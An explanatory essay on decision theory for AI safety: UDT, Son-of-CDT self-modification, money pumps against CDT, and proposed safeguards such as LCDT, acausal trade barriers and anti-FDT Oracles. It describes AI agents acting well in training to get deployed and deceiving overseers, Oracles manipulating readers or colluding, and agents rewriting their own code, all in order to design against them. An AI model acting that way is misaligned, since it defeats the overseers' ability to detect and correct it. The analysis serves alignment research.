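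### A digit of pi in place of the coin

The trouble gets worse if the predictor uses a mathematical fact. Suppose she picks a distant digit of pi that neither she nor the agent has worked out. She asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd, and pays the agent $10,000 if it is even and she predicts that the agent would have paid had it been odd. The digit turns out to be odd.

An agent that had treated odd and even as equally likely would value a policy of paying at 4,950, as with the coin. But the digit's parity is a mathematical fact, and standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. An ideal reasoner would therefore give "even" a prior probability of zero, value paying at −100, and refuse. To pay, a UDT agent needs a prior that is uncertain about some mathematical truths, and it must keep using that prior after doing the calculation. People who work on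 UDT call this logical updatelessness.

Nobody knows how much mathematics such a prior should leave out. If it contains too much, the agent may already know the digit, but if it contains too little, the agent can't do the arithmetic needed to evaluate any policy. The agent also has to consider what the predictor would have done if the digit had been even, although it is mathematically impossible for that digit to be even.

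An agent that updates on its calculations will pay if asked to decide before it has worked out the digit, but refuse if asked afterwards. Doing the calculation can therefore hurt it, so it has a reason not to, just as the EDT agent has a reason to wear a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents never expect information to hurt them covers observations. It would extend to calculations only if someone developed a working version of logical updatelessness.

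Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, also has doubts. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness work. He also says that the commitment races Kokotajlo warned about extend into logical time, so an agent can get ahead of a rival by settling its policy after fewer calculations.

Dai is "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He suggests that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this line of work as new puzzles instead of a clear advance. One puzzle concerns values that refer to "me" or "now". An agent that cares only about what it will itself receive has no reason to value a reward in a branch it isn't in. UDT avoids this problem by assuming that agents don't have such values, but Dai thinks humans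 seem to have them.

Another of his puzzles bears on the argument that paying must be right because payers end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as their strongest argument for FDT. Suppose that 99% of a population follows UDT and 1% follows CDT, that nobody can tell them apart, and that they are paired at random for a one-off prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the copy dilemma. The UDT agents cooperate and average 990,000, while the CDT agents defect and average 991,000. The UDT agents can't gain by defecting, because they would all defect together and everyone would get 1,000. So they have made the best choice open to them and still earn less than the CDT agents, much as two-boxers say they do compared with one-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

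## Would a CDT agent remain a CDT agent?

If a CDT agent can rewrite its own code, it chooses a decision rule by comparing what each option would cause. A new rule can change what a predictor finds when she later examines the agent, and so can cause her to fill an opaque box. The agent's later choice between the boxes can't affect what she put in them. Xu and Hubinger therefore say that CDT lacks the fifth property on their list, which is never turning into or creating an agent of another kind.

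### A rewrite on Monday

Suppose a CDT agent gains access to its code on Monday and will face two Newcomb problems on Wednesday, each with the usual sums. One predictor examined the agent on Sunday and filled or left empty her box then. The other will examine it on Tuesday. Each is right 99% of the time, and Sunday's predictor took into account that the agent might rewrite itself. The agent expects to take both boxes in her problem, so it gives her opaque box a 1% chance of being full. By CDT's reckoning on Monday, the possible rules are worth:

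| Rule adopted on Monday | From Sunday's predictor | From Tuesday's predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT: two boxes both times | 11,000 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| FDT: one box both times | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two boxes for Sunday's, one for Tuesday's | 11,000 | 990,000 | 1,001,000 |

The 1% is the same in every row because nothing the agent does on Monday can affect Sunday's box. The agent therefore adopts the last rule, which people who discuss these problems online call "Son-of-CDT". An agent that had followed FDT all along would have expected 990,000 from each predictor, or 1,980,000 in total.

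Son-of-CDT beats FDT by only 1,000 in this calculation. The agent would adopt plain FDT instead if writing the exception for Sunday's predictor cost more than 1,000, or if Tuesday's predictor filled her box only for agents that would take only one box from each predictor.

According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t will from then on do whatever would have been best according to the causal relations that CDT recognised at t. The paper illustrates this with copying. If someone is going to copy the agent on Tuesday, a rewrite on Monday changes both copies. With the payoffs of the copy dilemma, a rule of cooperating with the other copy then brings in 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. If the copying happened on Sunday, the agent expects a rewrite to change only itself and lose it 1,000, so it declines, although the other copy is reasoning in the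 same way and will do whatever it does.

The dates are shorthand for what the rewrite can affect. A predictor might work after the rewrite from a copy of the code made before it, and calculate from that copy what the agent would turn itself into. Even if her prediction were perfect, the rewrite couldn't influence it, so Son-of-CDT would take both boxes. Arbital's page *Son of CDT* says such an agent treats the moment the CDT agent produced its code as having "magical significance".

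Counterfactual mugging is similar. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Monday, the predictor examines it on Tuesday, and it learns on Wednesday that the coin landed tails. On Monday, a policy of paying was worth 4,950, so Son-of-CDT pays, even if the coin landed on Sunday. It refuses only if it already knew the result on Monday or if the predictor's information predates the rewrite. This narrows Xu and Hubinger's claim that CDT agents will modify themselves to accept muggings and acausal trades, because they will accept only those that the rewrite can still influence.

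A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) imagined two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who commit to one-boxing in case they ever meet a predictor. They extend the commitment to all similar problems and end up with something like FDT, without ever doubting CDT. Another commenter replied that they would still take both boxes if the predictor had acted before their conversation, even if the predictor could foresee how it would end. Vladimir Nesov compared this to a loss of values. Over time, a CDT agent stops caring about what it can no longer affect, and rewriting itself prevents further losses without reversing earlier ones. The agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself soon, since waiting until Wednesday, after the second examination, would cost it 979,000.

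### When both verdicts hold

Because a rewrite is a commitment device, whether a CDT agent has property 2 or property 5 depends on its opportunities:

| The agent's situation | Property 2: unable to precommit | Property 5: never becomes or creates another kind of agent |
|---|---|---|
| It can't change its code, build other agents or use any other device | Yes | Yes, but only for lack of opportunity |
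| It can rewrite itself before a predictor examines it | No | No |

Xu and Hubinger answered yes for property 2 and no for property 5, which matches neither row. Both answers are correct if property 2 concerns what the agent can do just by resolving to do it, and property 5 concerns what it would do if it had access to its code. But then designers who rely on the agent's inability to commit have to keep it away from its own code and stop it from building a separate agent to act for it.

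The verdict on property 5 also assumes that the agent cares about what happens after the rewrite. On Monday, Xu and Hubinger's time-limited myopic agent gives no weight to Wednesday's money, so all the rules in the first table are worth 0 to it, and even the smallest cost would stop it from rewriting itself. It would want a rewrite only if the examination and the reward both came within the present episode. A myopic CDT agent is much closer to having property 5 than an ordinary one. This protection is weak, though, because an agent that is indifferent to rewriting itself also has no reason to avoid it.

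A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* considers myopia hard to guarantee even in an AI that seeks reward, because long-term values seem likely to prevail as it reasons for longer. If that happened, the agent would no longer be myopic and would have a reason to rewrite itself.

### Is instability a fault?

Yudkowsky and Soares criticize CDT because, by its own standard, its followers should abandon it. They imagine someone hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones, who might otherwise adopt the "correct" theory and do worse.

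Carlsmith also rejects CDT, mainly because it defects against exact copies, but he thinks this argument is insufficient as it stands. If a superintelligence gave millions to anyone who believed that Paris was in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false. He suggests that the argument could work if it were limited to rewrites with robust advantages or to problems that we consider fair. Tuesday's predictor seems fair, but a causal theorist can grant this and still say that the rewrite was a sensible act that produced an irrational agent.

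### Buying an empty box

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can blame the predictor for leaving the opaque box empty. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a CDT agent loses money it could have kept by walking away.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a box he buys has money in it only 25% of the time. His average loss is

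1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25.

An EDT buyer keeps his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer understand FDT to recommend the same.

A CDT buyer assigns credences p₀, p₁ and p₂ to the seller having predicted that he buys nothing, box 1 or box 2. He therefore believes that box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. He values buying that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

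Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this into a certain loss. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. On Monday he can't control what he will do on Tuesday, so he predicts his own behaviour as an onlooker would and expects to lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

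Rewriting himself on Monday wouldn't help, because the seller has already made the prediction by then. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss "policy-CDT", which follows on Tuesday the plan that CDT would have committed to on Monday. An agent that follows it avoids the fee, since planning to buy nothing is clearly better than paying to cancel. But if the agent judges the plans "buy box 1" and "buy box 2" by Monday's credences, at least one still looks worth $0.50. The agent then buys a box and loses $0.25 on average instead of $0.20 for certain. A rewrite on Saturday would have worked, because the seller would then have examined an agent that buys nothing.

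Policy-CDT also needs a rule for when planning starts. In another of their examples, a predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent decided on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, one version of policy-CDT plans from Thursday and one-boxes. If the agent had no decision to make before the scan, that version two-boxes.

### What a causal theorist can say

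The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, so she can profit even if, as a causal theorist might reply, a good CDT agent would be hard to predict. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. A CDT buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

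Tossing a coin would help him if the seller couldn't foresee the result. But CDT permits randomising only between options of equal expected value, so it doesn't require him to toss one. If she can see him using a coin and empties both boxes when he does, CDT rules out tossing it.

A causal theorist can also defend the Monday payment by pointing out that agents reasonably judge things differently at different times. For example, a CDT agent stops favouring one-boxing once the predictor has scanned it, and an EDT agent stops once it sees inside transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the buyer learns nothing relevant and loses no influence over the boxes between Monday and Tuesday, so his judgement changes only because a future choice has become a present one.

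In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On his preferred version of CDT, an option must still look best at the moment of choosing. A buyer about to take box 1 expects the money to be in box 2, and vice versa. A buyer about to take neither expects both to be full. No option meets the condition, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT buyer, who gets nothing.

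If she can foresee it, he has no stable state to settle into. Schwarz suspects that buying nothing is then better, but he also allows that rationality might neither permit nor forbid any option. This defends CDT against the charge that it recommends a sure loss, but it is less useful for designing an AI system, which will do something even when its decision theory recommends nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a repair that keeps two-boxing. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is, and judge each option by its worst case. He would then buy neither box, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by $1,000 on every distribution.

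Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more puzzling. An agent chooses one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after that and −$100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent holds A. If it is about to swap, the predictor has probably predicted that it would end up with B, so A contains −$100 and B contains $0. If it is about to keep A, A contains $0 and B contains $100. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A and swapping costs $60, so a CDT agent always swaps and nearly always loses $60. An EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz accepts this result and says that the set-up favours EDT agents, as in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor put $0 in the box they chose first and −$100 in the one a CDT agent chose first.

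In *Frustration and Delay*, a CDT agent turns down free money. A scan has already shown which of two boxes the agent will eventually take, and $1,000,000 was put in the other. The agent can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose in five minutes. It thinks at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to hold the million if it takes that box now, but it expects its later self to pick the empty one. It therefore refuses the $1,000 and probably picks the empty box anyway.

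*Dutch-Booking CDT* proposes a general way to exploit such gaps. A bookmaker sells the agent one bet as part of the act, when the agent uses causal expectations, and another immediately afterwards, when it uses evidential ones. But this may work only if the agent doesn't expect the second bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer rejected a similar scheme, in which the seller charges the buyer to undo the purchase, because a CDT buyer who expected the second offer might not buy in the first place.

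### Can anyone run Newcomb Insurance?

In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case, the agent also bets on whether the predictor foresaw its choice of boxes. CDT leads the agent to make a sequence of choices that earns $50 less than another sequence would. Schwarz replies that the agent can't control both steps at once. Neal argues instead that nobody could run the game without simulating the participants' thoughts.

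He begins with an agent that uses CDT to choose a complete plan. Only two plans are not beaten outright by another, and both end with a bet that the predictor was wrong. The one-box plan pays $75 for certain. The two-box plan pays $175 if she predicted one box and loses $25 if she predicted two. Suppose she is right 80% of the time. An agent leaning towards two boxes values that plan at 0.2 × 175 − 0.8 × 25 = $15, which is less than $75, so it switches to one box. It then thinks she probably predicted one box, values the two-box plan at $135, and switches back.

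Neal imagines giving this agent a display showing "1" or "2", a button that changes the number, and a timer that makes the displayed number final at some unknown moment within ten minutes. The agent would keep pressing the button, and each number would be displayed about half the time, so the final choice would be effectively random. A predictor relying on facts about the agent's background would then be right only half the time, but the game requires her to be right more than 75% of the time. Neal argues that the rules can't solve this by forbidding randomisation, because following CDT leads the agent to randomise.

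If the predictor does simulate the participant, Neal again assumes that the agent is equally likely to be the participant or the simulation, and that it cares about the real participant's money. The table shows each plan's average payoff in dollars, depending on what the agent expects its other instance to do. "Right" and "wrong" are bets on whether the prediction is correct.

| Other instance's plan | One box, right | One box, wrong | Two boxes, right | Two boxes, wrong |
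|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, right | 125 | 100 | −25 | 50 |
| One box, wrong | 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Two boxes, right | −25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Two boxes, wrong | 50 | 125 | 0 | −25 |

"One box, right" is the only plan that remains best when the agent expects its other instance to follow it too. CDT can therefore settle on it, as EDT does, and the agent will still want to make that bet when the time comes. But Neal doubts that any simulation could track such unstable deliberation closely enough.

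His answer is persuasive for human participants. But a program would press the button at moments fixed by its code and inputs, so a predictor could predict its choice by running the same code. If the program cared only about its own winnings, the possibility that it was the simulation wouldn't lead it to Neal's solution, and Ahmed's puzzle would remain.

Neal leaves open whether Oesterheld and Conitzer's case is impossible to run in the same way. Simulation alone doesn't resolve the case. Suppose the seller predicts with a perfect simulation, and the buyer expects his other instance to buy nothing. If he is real, both boxes are full and buying gains him $2. If he is the simulation, his choice makes no difference to the real buyer, who buys nothing. Buying is therefore worth $1 on average, so the buyer still can't settle on buying nothing.

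### Would FDT and UDT agents stay as they are?

Yudkowsky and Soares have an intuition that the correct theory would endorse its own use, but they don't prove that FDT does. There seems to be no published proof for UDT either, though there is a simple argument for UDT 1.1, the version that chooses whole policies. The argument assumes that an agent's rule affects the outcome only through the acts it assigns to each observation. Any successor the agent could build would carry out some policy, and UDT 1.1 already carries out the best one according to its prior, so by that prior no successor can do better. On Monday, for example, a UDT agent values one-boxing for both predictors at 1,980,000 and becoming Son-of-CDT at 1,001,000.

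The argument is close to a restatement of UDT's definition, and it depends heavily on the assumption that only acts matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that for any theory, there is a problem where it does worse than some rival because the problem rewards agents simply for using the rival. A UDT agent would turn itself into a CDT agent for a million dollars if it expected the change to cost less than that. So no theory is stable in every problem.

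FDT's 2017 formula can be unstable even when only acts matter. In the problem with numbered copies, which pays 10 only if the copies choose differently, the formula evaluates each copy's output separately. An agent that expected both of its future copies to choose A would therefore expect a payoff of 0. If it could rewrite itself before being copied, it would adopt the rule "A on 1, B on 2" and get 10. The version of FDT that chooses whole policies would not need to rewrite itself. But for agents that are uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world, proving either theory stable would require an account of logical uncertainty, which nobody has yet.

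An agent may also want to change its values while keeping its decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai claims that values referring to "me" or "now" are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with such values may not want to keep them. Suppose an agent cares about its own money and is about to be copied. It may regard both copies as its future self and want copy 1 to give up $1 whenever this would bring copy 2 $10. After the copying, copy 1 cares only about its own money and does not want to pay. The original agent therefore has a reason to change what its copies will care about, whichever decision theory they follow.

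## Can a theory be designed to have all five properties?

A CDT agent rewrites itself because the rewrite can change what predictors and partners do later. An agent that planned as though it could never change anyone's decision would lack that motive. Hubinger and a co-author proposed a theory of this kind in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (LCDT is short for "lonely CDT"). They also objected that a CDT agent that cares about its future will deceive people whenever that helps it achieve its goals, since deception can work through ordinary causes, with no copies or predictors involved.

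### Cutting the links to other agents

An LCDT agent plans in a causal graph, as a CDT agent does. Before comparing its options, it traces every path from its present decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions, and cuts the last link in each one.

It still needs a probability for each thing the other agent might do. It gets these by averaging over a fixed prior about its own present act. If A is that act, H is the other agent's decision and π is the prior, then

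P′(H = h) = Σ π(a) × P(H = h | do(A = a)),

where the sum runs over the acts a. The LCDT agent uses the same P′ for every act it evaluates.

Suppose a system in training can behave well or grab a reward of 1. An overseer sees what it does and decides whether to deploy it. Deployment is worth 10 to the system. She deploys it with probability 90% if it behaves well and 10% if it grabs the reward. The causal graph has arrows from the system's act to the overseer's decision, and from each of these to the system's utility. An LCDT agent cuts the arrow from its act to the overseer's decision.

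| | Behave | Grab |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, with the link intact | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 |
| LCDT, with the link cut and a 50–50 prior | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |

The CDT agent behaves well until it is deployed, while the LCDT agent grabs the reward in front of the overseer. The choice of prior makes no difference here because it adds the same amount to both options. The prior could matter if the two effects interacted, for example if grabbing the reward also made deployment less valuable.

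Hubinger wants the system to grab the reward. He doesn't expect LCDT to make an agent's goals good. He wants an agent that misbehaves after deployment only if it also misbehaves in training, where developers can see the fault and correct it.

In one of the post's tests, an agent scores by matching a human's choices over several rounds. As an illustration, suppose a match is worth 1 point in each of the first two rounds and 10 in the third. The agent knows what the human will choose in the first two rounds. In the third, the human copies the agent if it missed both times, and otherwise chooses at random between two options. Matching in the first two rounds gives an expected total of 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, while missing both gives 10, so CDT and EDT agents miss on purpose. An LCDT agent matches because it assumes that nothing it does will affect the human's choice in round three.

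Another test adapts the absent-minded driver. The agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. Defecting in training gives it 1 and ends the run, while cooperating takes it on to deployment, where defecting gives 4 and cooperating gives 0. With one step of each kind, a plan of cooperating with probability p is worth

(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) = 1 + 3p − 4p²,

which is highest at p = 3/8. A CDT agent with SIA credences can therefore settle on cooperating 3/8 of the time. (The post gives 1/3 as the usual answer for the probability of defecting. That fits the original driver's payoffs, but with these it is 5/8.) An LCDT agent always defects. It thinks its act makes no difference if it is in training, because the overseer's response seems fixed, and it prefers to defect if it is in deployment.

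Hubinger and his co-author tried other cuts. An agent that cuts only the links beyond the next decision still deceives, and it rewrites itself in nearly every test where it can. An agent that also cuts the links between all the other agents can't model how people respond to each other.

### How LCDT scores

The post doesn't score LCDT on Xu and Hubinger's list, so most of these scores are inferences from the definition.

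| Property | Does LCDT have it? | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defects against copies and takes both boxes | Yes, unless it may be a simulation whose choice fills the box automatically | Inferred |
| 2. Cheats on acausal deals and can't precommit | It sees no point in committing, but none in pretending either | The authors state that it ignores its influence on its later decisions; the rest is inferred |
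| 3. Never reasons about anthropic uncertainty | No | Inferred |
| 4. Never accepts counterfactual muggings | It refuses to pay, but doesn't reliably show low cards | Inferred |
| 5. Never becomes or creates another kind of agent | It has no motive to in the authors' tests | Stated |

LCDT does better than CDT on property 1 when the predictor runs simulations. An LCDT agent treats the predictor's decision as fixed, so it takes both boxes regardless of how likely it is to be the simulation or how much it cares about the real participant's money.

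This works only if an agent decides what goes in the box. A commenter on the post imagined a hostile agent that runs 1,000 copies of an LCDT agent and rewards each copy for doing what the hostile agent wants. If a simple program checks the copies' actions and hands out the rewards, there is no later decision to cut. An LCDT agent that thinks it is probably one of the copies will then comply. LCDT also lacks property 3, and its success in the training test depends on lacking it. An LCDT agent certain it was in training would be indifferent between defecting and cooperating there.

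An LCDT hitchhiker in the desert assumes that the driver's decision is already fixed. It therefore sees no reason to lie to her or to set up an irrevocable bank transfer, which would cost it $1,000 if she rescued it. It ignores threats and offers for the same reason, but in a game of chicken it would still swerve if the other driver had already thrown out his steering wheel.

In the poker game, showing a low card helps player A only because it changes the number that player B states. An LCDT agent leaves that effect out of its calculation, so it expects the same loss whether it shows the card or hides it. A CDT agent always shows the card, which is what Xu and Hubinger wanted.

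The paper's claim about property 5 rests on tests in which the agent can change its own algorithm. The most revealing test involves HCH, an idealised system of humans who consult simulated humans, who consult others in turn. The agent scores by predicting HCH's output. A CDT agent that can alter its internal model of HCH will make the model always give the same answer, which is easier to predict. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in altering anything, so according to the paper it should do nothing, since that takes the least effort. Hubinger argued in the comments that an agent that starts using LCDT shouldn't stop, because it can never believe that modifying itself will achieve anything.

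That seems too strong. Suppose a simple scanner, which isn't an agent, will read the agent's code tomorrow and fill an opaque box if the code is a one-boxer's. No agent makes a decision on the causal path from rewriting the code to filling the box, so LCDT leaves that path intact. With the usual sums and 99% accuracy, the agent values the rewrite at 980,000 and therefore rewrites its code.

LCDT also doesn't replace indifference to the future. In Xu and Hubinger's button game, pressing the button causes the −10 in the next episode without any agent's decision in between. An LCDT agent that cared about that episode would refrain from pressing, so it would have to be time-limited as well.

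### Planning in a world that doesn't fit together

Joe Collman pointed out that an LCDT agent has to plan with conflicting beliefs. For example, if you are flying a kite and the agent is considering whether to burn it, the agent can't assume that burning the kite will change your decision. It may therefore be 99% sure the kite is gone and 80% sure you will go on flying it.

Hubinger accepted this and replied that the conflict arises only at the moment of decision, because the agent learns about the world separately, using a model that includes the links. Koen Holtman, who works on similar designs, added that the calculation won't break down, because a causal model always returns some score for each act. In his example, the agent predicts that you would stand there moving an invisible kite. He worried instead that a strange enough model would lead to useless or dangerous choices.

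Collman gave the example of an LCDT agent that deletes itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will do the same things regardless. Whether it does so may depend on how its causal graph is drawn. Deletion looks useful if an arrow runs straight from "delete" to "available memory", but pointless if the path goes through the future self's use of memory and the agent treats that use as fixed. More generally, an LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm for a tiny gain if the harm passes through other agents' decisions.

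Hubinger answered that developers would see the agent delete itself in training and correct it. This is reasonable for self-deletion but less reassuring for acts that do lasting harm the first time they happen.

Long-term plans are another difficulty. Suppose an agent can pay 1 today to start building a factory, which will be worth 10 if its future self finishes it. If the agent's prior gives probability f to finishing, starting has an expected value of 10f − 1. An agent that expects its future self to do nothing never starts, and a commenter worried that it also wouldn't gather information or think a problem through. An agent that expects to carry on much as it does now starts whenever f is above 10%, so it can make long-term plans again. The authors agreed, and said they didn't know where the prior should come from.

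### Who counts as an agent?

LCDT's guarantees disappear if the graph doesn't mark people as agents. The post concedes that if the system models a human as a mechanism made of parts, none of which is an agent, it may be willing to deceive that human. One commenter imagined the system reasoning that it could never influence a person, but had found some inputs to a biological neural network that produced useful outputs. The authors hope that a capable system will learn the concept of agency anyway. They also suggest training it to copy people's habit of seeing agents everywhere, so that it errs on the side of caution.

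Marking the right nodes still leaves a loophole. Collman imagined an agent that swaps the wires behind two buttons before someone presses one, which changes what the button does but not which button they press. The reply was that this isn't deception, since the agent has no reason to hide the swap, but Collman noted that the agent has no reason to mention it either.

Holtman compared LCDT with work on causal influence diagrams, graphs that mark decision and utility variables so that researchers can see what an agent has an incentive to control. In his description, the designer starts with an accurate model of the world and deliberately makes it inaccurate. The agent finds the best act in the edited model and performs it in the real world. In terms of the diagrams, cutting the links removes the agent's incentive to control later decisions.

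The comparison also shows that the definition leaves open where the accurate model comes from, how to find the decisions in it, and whether the prior may take account of earlier events. One node in a learned model might cover a whole room, including the people and the vases, and the designer would have to split it. Even so, Holtman thinks imperfect marking would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

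Holtman also considered agents that learn from rewards. If a human gives the reward, an LCDT agent assumes that its actions can't affect the human's judgement, so it rates every policy equally and stops responding to the reward. If a sensor gives the reward, the agent can work normally and has less incentive to manipulate bystanders. He concluded that LCDT could be a useful but imperfect safety mechanism, and that limiting an agent's time horizon was about as useful.

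"LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" had already conceded that an LCDT agent can't even ask someone to open a door. It proposes using the agent to imitate HCH, a task in which the agent only has to make its output match a prediction, without influencing anyone. Collman objected that an accurate simulation of HCH would presumably contain agents, and that the LCDT agent would misjudge any adjustment whose effects passed through them. Hubinger called this a real concern and hoped that the system could do the simulation without creating agents inside it. An April 2026 post on getting long-term forecasts from myopic "fitness-seekers" links to the LCDT proposal.

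### Barriers to acausal trade

Xu and Hubinger also list partial remedies by other researchers, including two proposals by Stuart Armstrong for stopping acausal trade. He developed these partly for Oracles, which *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes as AIs that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that most Oracles would still have a motive to manipulate people through their answers.

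A counterfactual Oracle receives a reward only if an unlikely random event hides its answer from everyone, so its answer can't affect its reward through human readers. But if people read a second Oracle's answer while the first one's is hidden, the second could manipulate them into rewarding the first. Two Oracles that reason alike might do this for each other without communicating.

Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* changes what an agent wants instead of how it decides. Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. They can't affect each other, but they reason identically. Each can make one item it values itself or ten that the other values, so they cooperate and Clippy gets ten paperclips. Armstrong then replaces Clippy's utility p with

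p′ = p − E(p | ¬X),

where X is the event, almost certain to happen, that switches Clippy on. The term subtracted is the number of paperclips to expect if Clippy never runs. Stapley's utility changes in the same way.

| | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 | 1 |
| Paperclips expected if Clippy never runs | 10 | 0 |
| Clippy's new utility | 0 | 1 |

Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is running, so it would make the ten paperclips even if Clippy weren't, and Clippy no longer gets credit for them. Both agents now defect. A commenter objected that anyone who can choose an agent's utility function can obviously make it defect. The reply was that the formula removes whatever the agent would gain from acausal trade, without the designer having to know how much that is.

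This helps with the part of property 2 about refusing deals, and with defecting against copies. It may also fit property 5 better than CDT does, since an agent that no longer values the trade has no reason to rewrite itself to make it. But another commenter worried that such an agent might replace other paperclip producers with its own subagents, so that more of the total number of paperclips depended on its having been switched on. The barrier also fails if other agents can check whether the agent is running, or if the agent may be in a simulation whose creators can respond to what it does. Armstrong suggested giving less weight to outcomes in worlds that don't appear to follow the known laws of physics, but an agent designed this way would make mistakes if it really were in a simulation.

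Xu and Hubinger also cite his later proposal for Oracles that reject every deal, which is motivated by a weakness in CDT. Suppose two Oracles get 1 each if both answer honestly, 10 each if both answer manipulatively, and nothing if they differ. A CDT Oracle won't make an acausal deal, but if the other Oracle follows FDT and has visibly committed itself to manipulation, the CDT Oracle's best reply is to manipulate people too.

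Armstrong's "anti-FDT" agent supposes that its decision function returns a harmless default answer and works out how everyone else would respond. It then holds those responses fixed and picks its own best act, as a CDT agent would. If the default is an honest answer, the other Oracle's best response is honesty, and the agent's best reply is also honesty. The agent defects against an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the default.

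The other Oracle now gains by seeming certain to manipulate people, so an anti-FDT agent has to recognise when it is only pretending. The anti-FDT agent also lacks property 5, because it would want to build a successor of a different kind. It needs something like property 3, since an Oracle that doesn't know which Oracle it is may choose what would be best for all of them. Armstrong would tell it to act as if it were the Oracle in a particular box at a particular time, even if it is somewhere else. A commenter replied that a distant superintelligence could simulate the Oracle receiving the same instruction, so the designers would have to rule out simulations before training it.

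Both proposals concern acausal effects, but an Oracle can also choose its answers for their causal effects. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a 2023 post, argues that, for safety, an Oracle would ideally consider neither kind of effect. It adds that such an Oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to train one.

### Planning with only the most probable world

For property 3, Xu and Hubinger point to *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen and colleagues. It describes an agent that plans using only the world model that is most probable given its evidence. Xu and Hubinger say this might avoid both anthropic uncertainty and acausal trade.

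A CDT agent that plans only with its most probable model would ignore small doubts about its situation. If it had a 1% credence in being a predictor's simulation, it would plan as if it were real and take both boxes. In the button game with a penalty after step 1000, an agent in a run of 1,200 steps would press the button, ignoring the chance that it was past step 1000.

But it also rounds large doubts up to certainty. In a run of more than 2,000 steps, the agent is probably past step 1,000, so it treats this as certain and refrains. An agent that thinks it is 51% likely to be a simulation acts as though it were sure. A commenter raised this objection to Xu and Hubinger, who agreed that the approach "doesn't help that much".

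The result can also depend on how the designers divide up the possibilities. Suppose an agent gives 40% to being real and 30% to each of two kinds of simulation. It plans as though it were real, although it thinks it is probably simulated. If the designers merged the two simulations into one model, it would plan as though it were simulated. If a single world contains both the real agent and its simulation, the agent can pick that world and still not know which of them it is, unless the model also specifies its position.

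### Weaknesses put in on purpose

The last remedy is more of a general claim about what designers could build. Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a superintelligent system could have lasting flaws in how it makes decisions. He calls such a flaw an Achilles heel if developers can introduce it, it stays in the system, and it causes failures in unusual situations but little harm in ordinary ones. Xu and Hubinger suggest that their dumb decision theory might be one with a chosen set of Achilles heels.

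Casper surveys nine candidates, including CDT, EDT, updating on observations before choosing, and corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people switch it off or change its goals. He counts a choice as a failure if a utility maximiser would have precommitted to choosing differently, so what he calls failures include behaviour that Xu and Hubinger wanted.

CDT easily meets most of Casper's conditions, but it has trouble staying in the system. Casper acknowledges that a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem would choose to overwrite its source code. His hypothesis therefore requires something like property 5, but he doesn't explain how to get it. Anyone who finds a flaw of this kind can also exploit it. In one of Casper's examples, a predictor takes money from a CDT agent round after round, much as Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller of boxes does.

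### What the remedies leave out

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LCDT | Much of 1, 4 and 5, and the inability to precommit in 2 | 3, and the pretence in 2 |
| Armstrong's altered utility | Refusing acausal deals (2) and defecting against copies (1) | 3, and causal commitments |
| Armstrong's anti-FDT agent | 1, and refusing deals (2) | 5, and it needs 3 from elsewhere |
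| Planning with the most probable world | 3, if that world is the right one | 5 |
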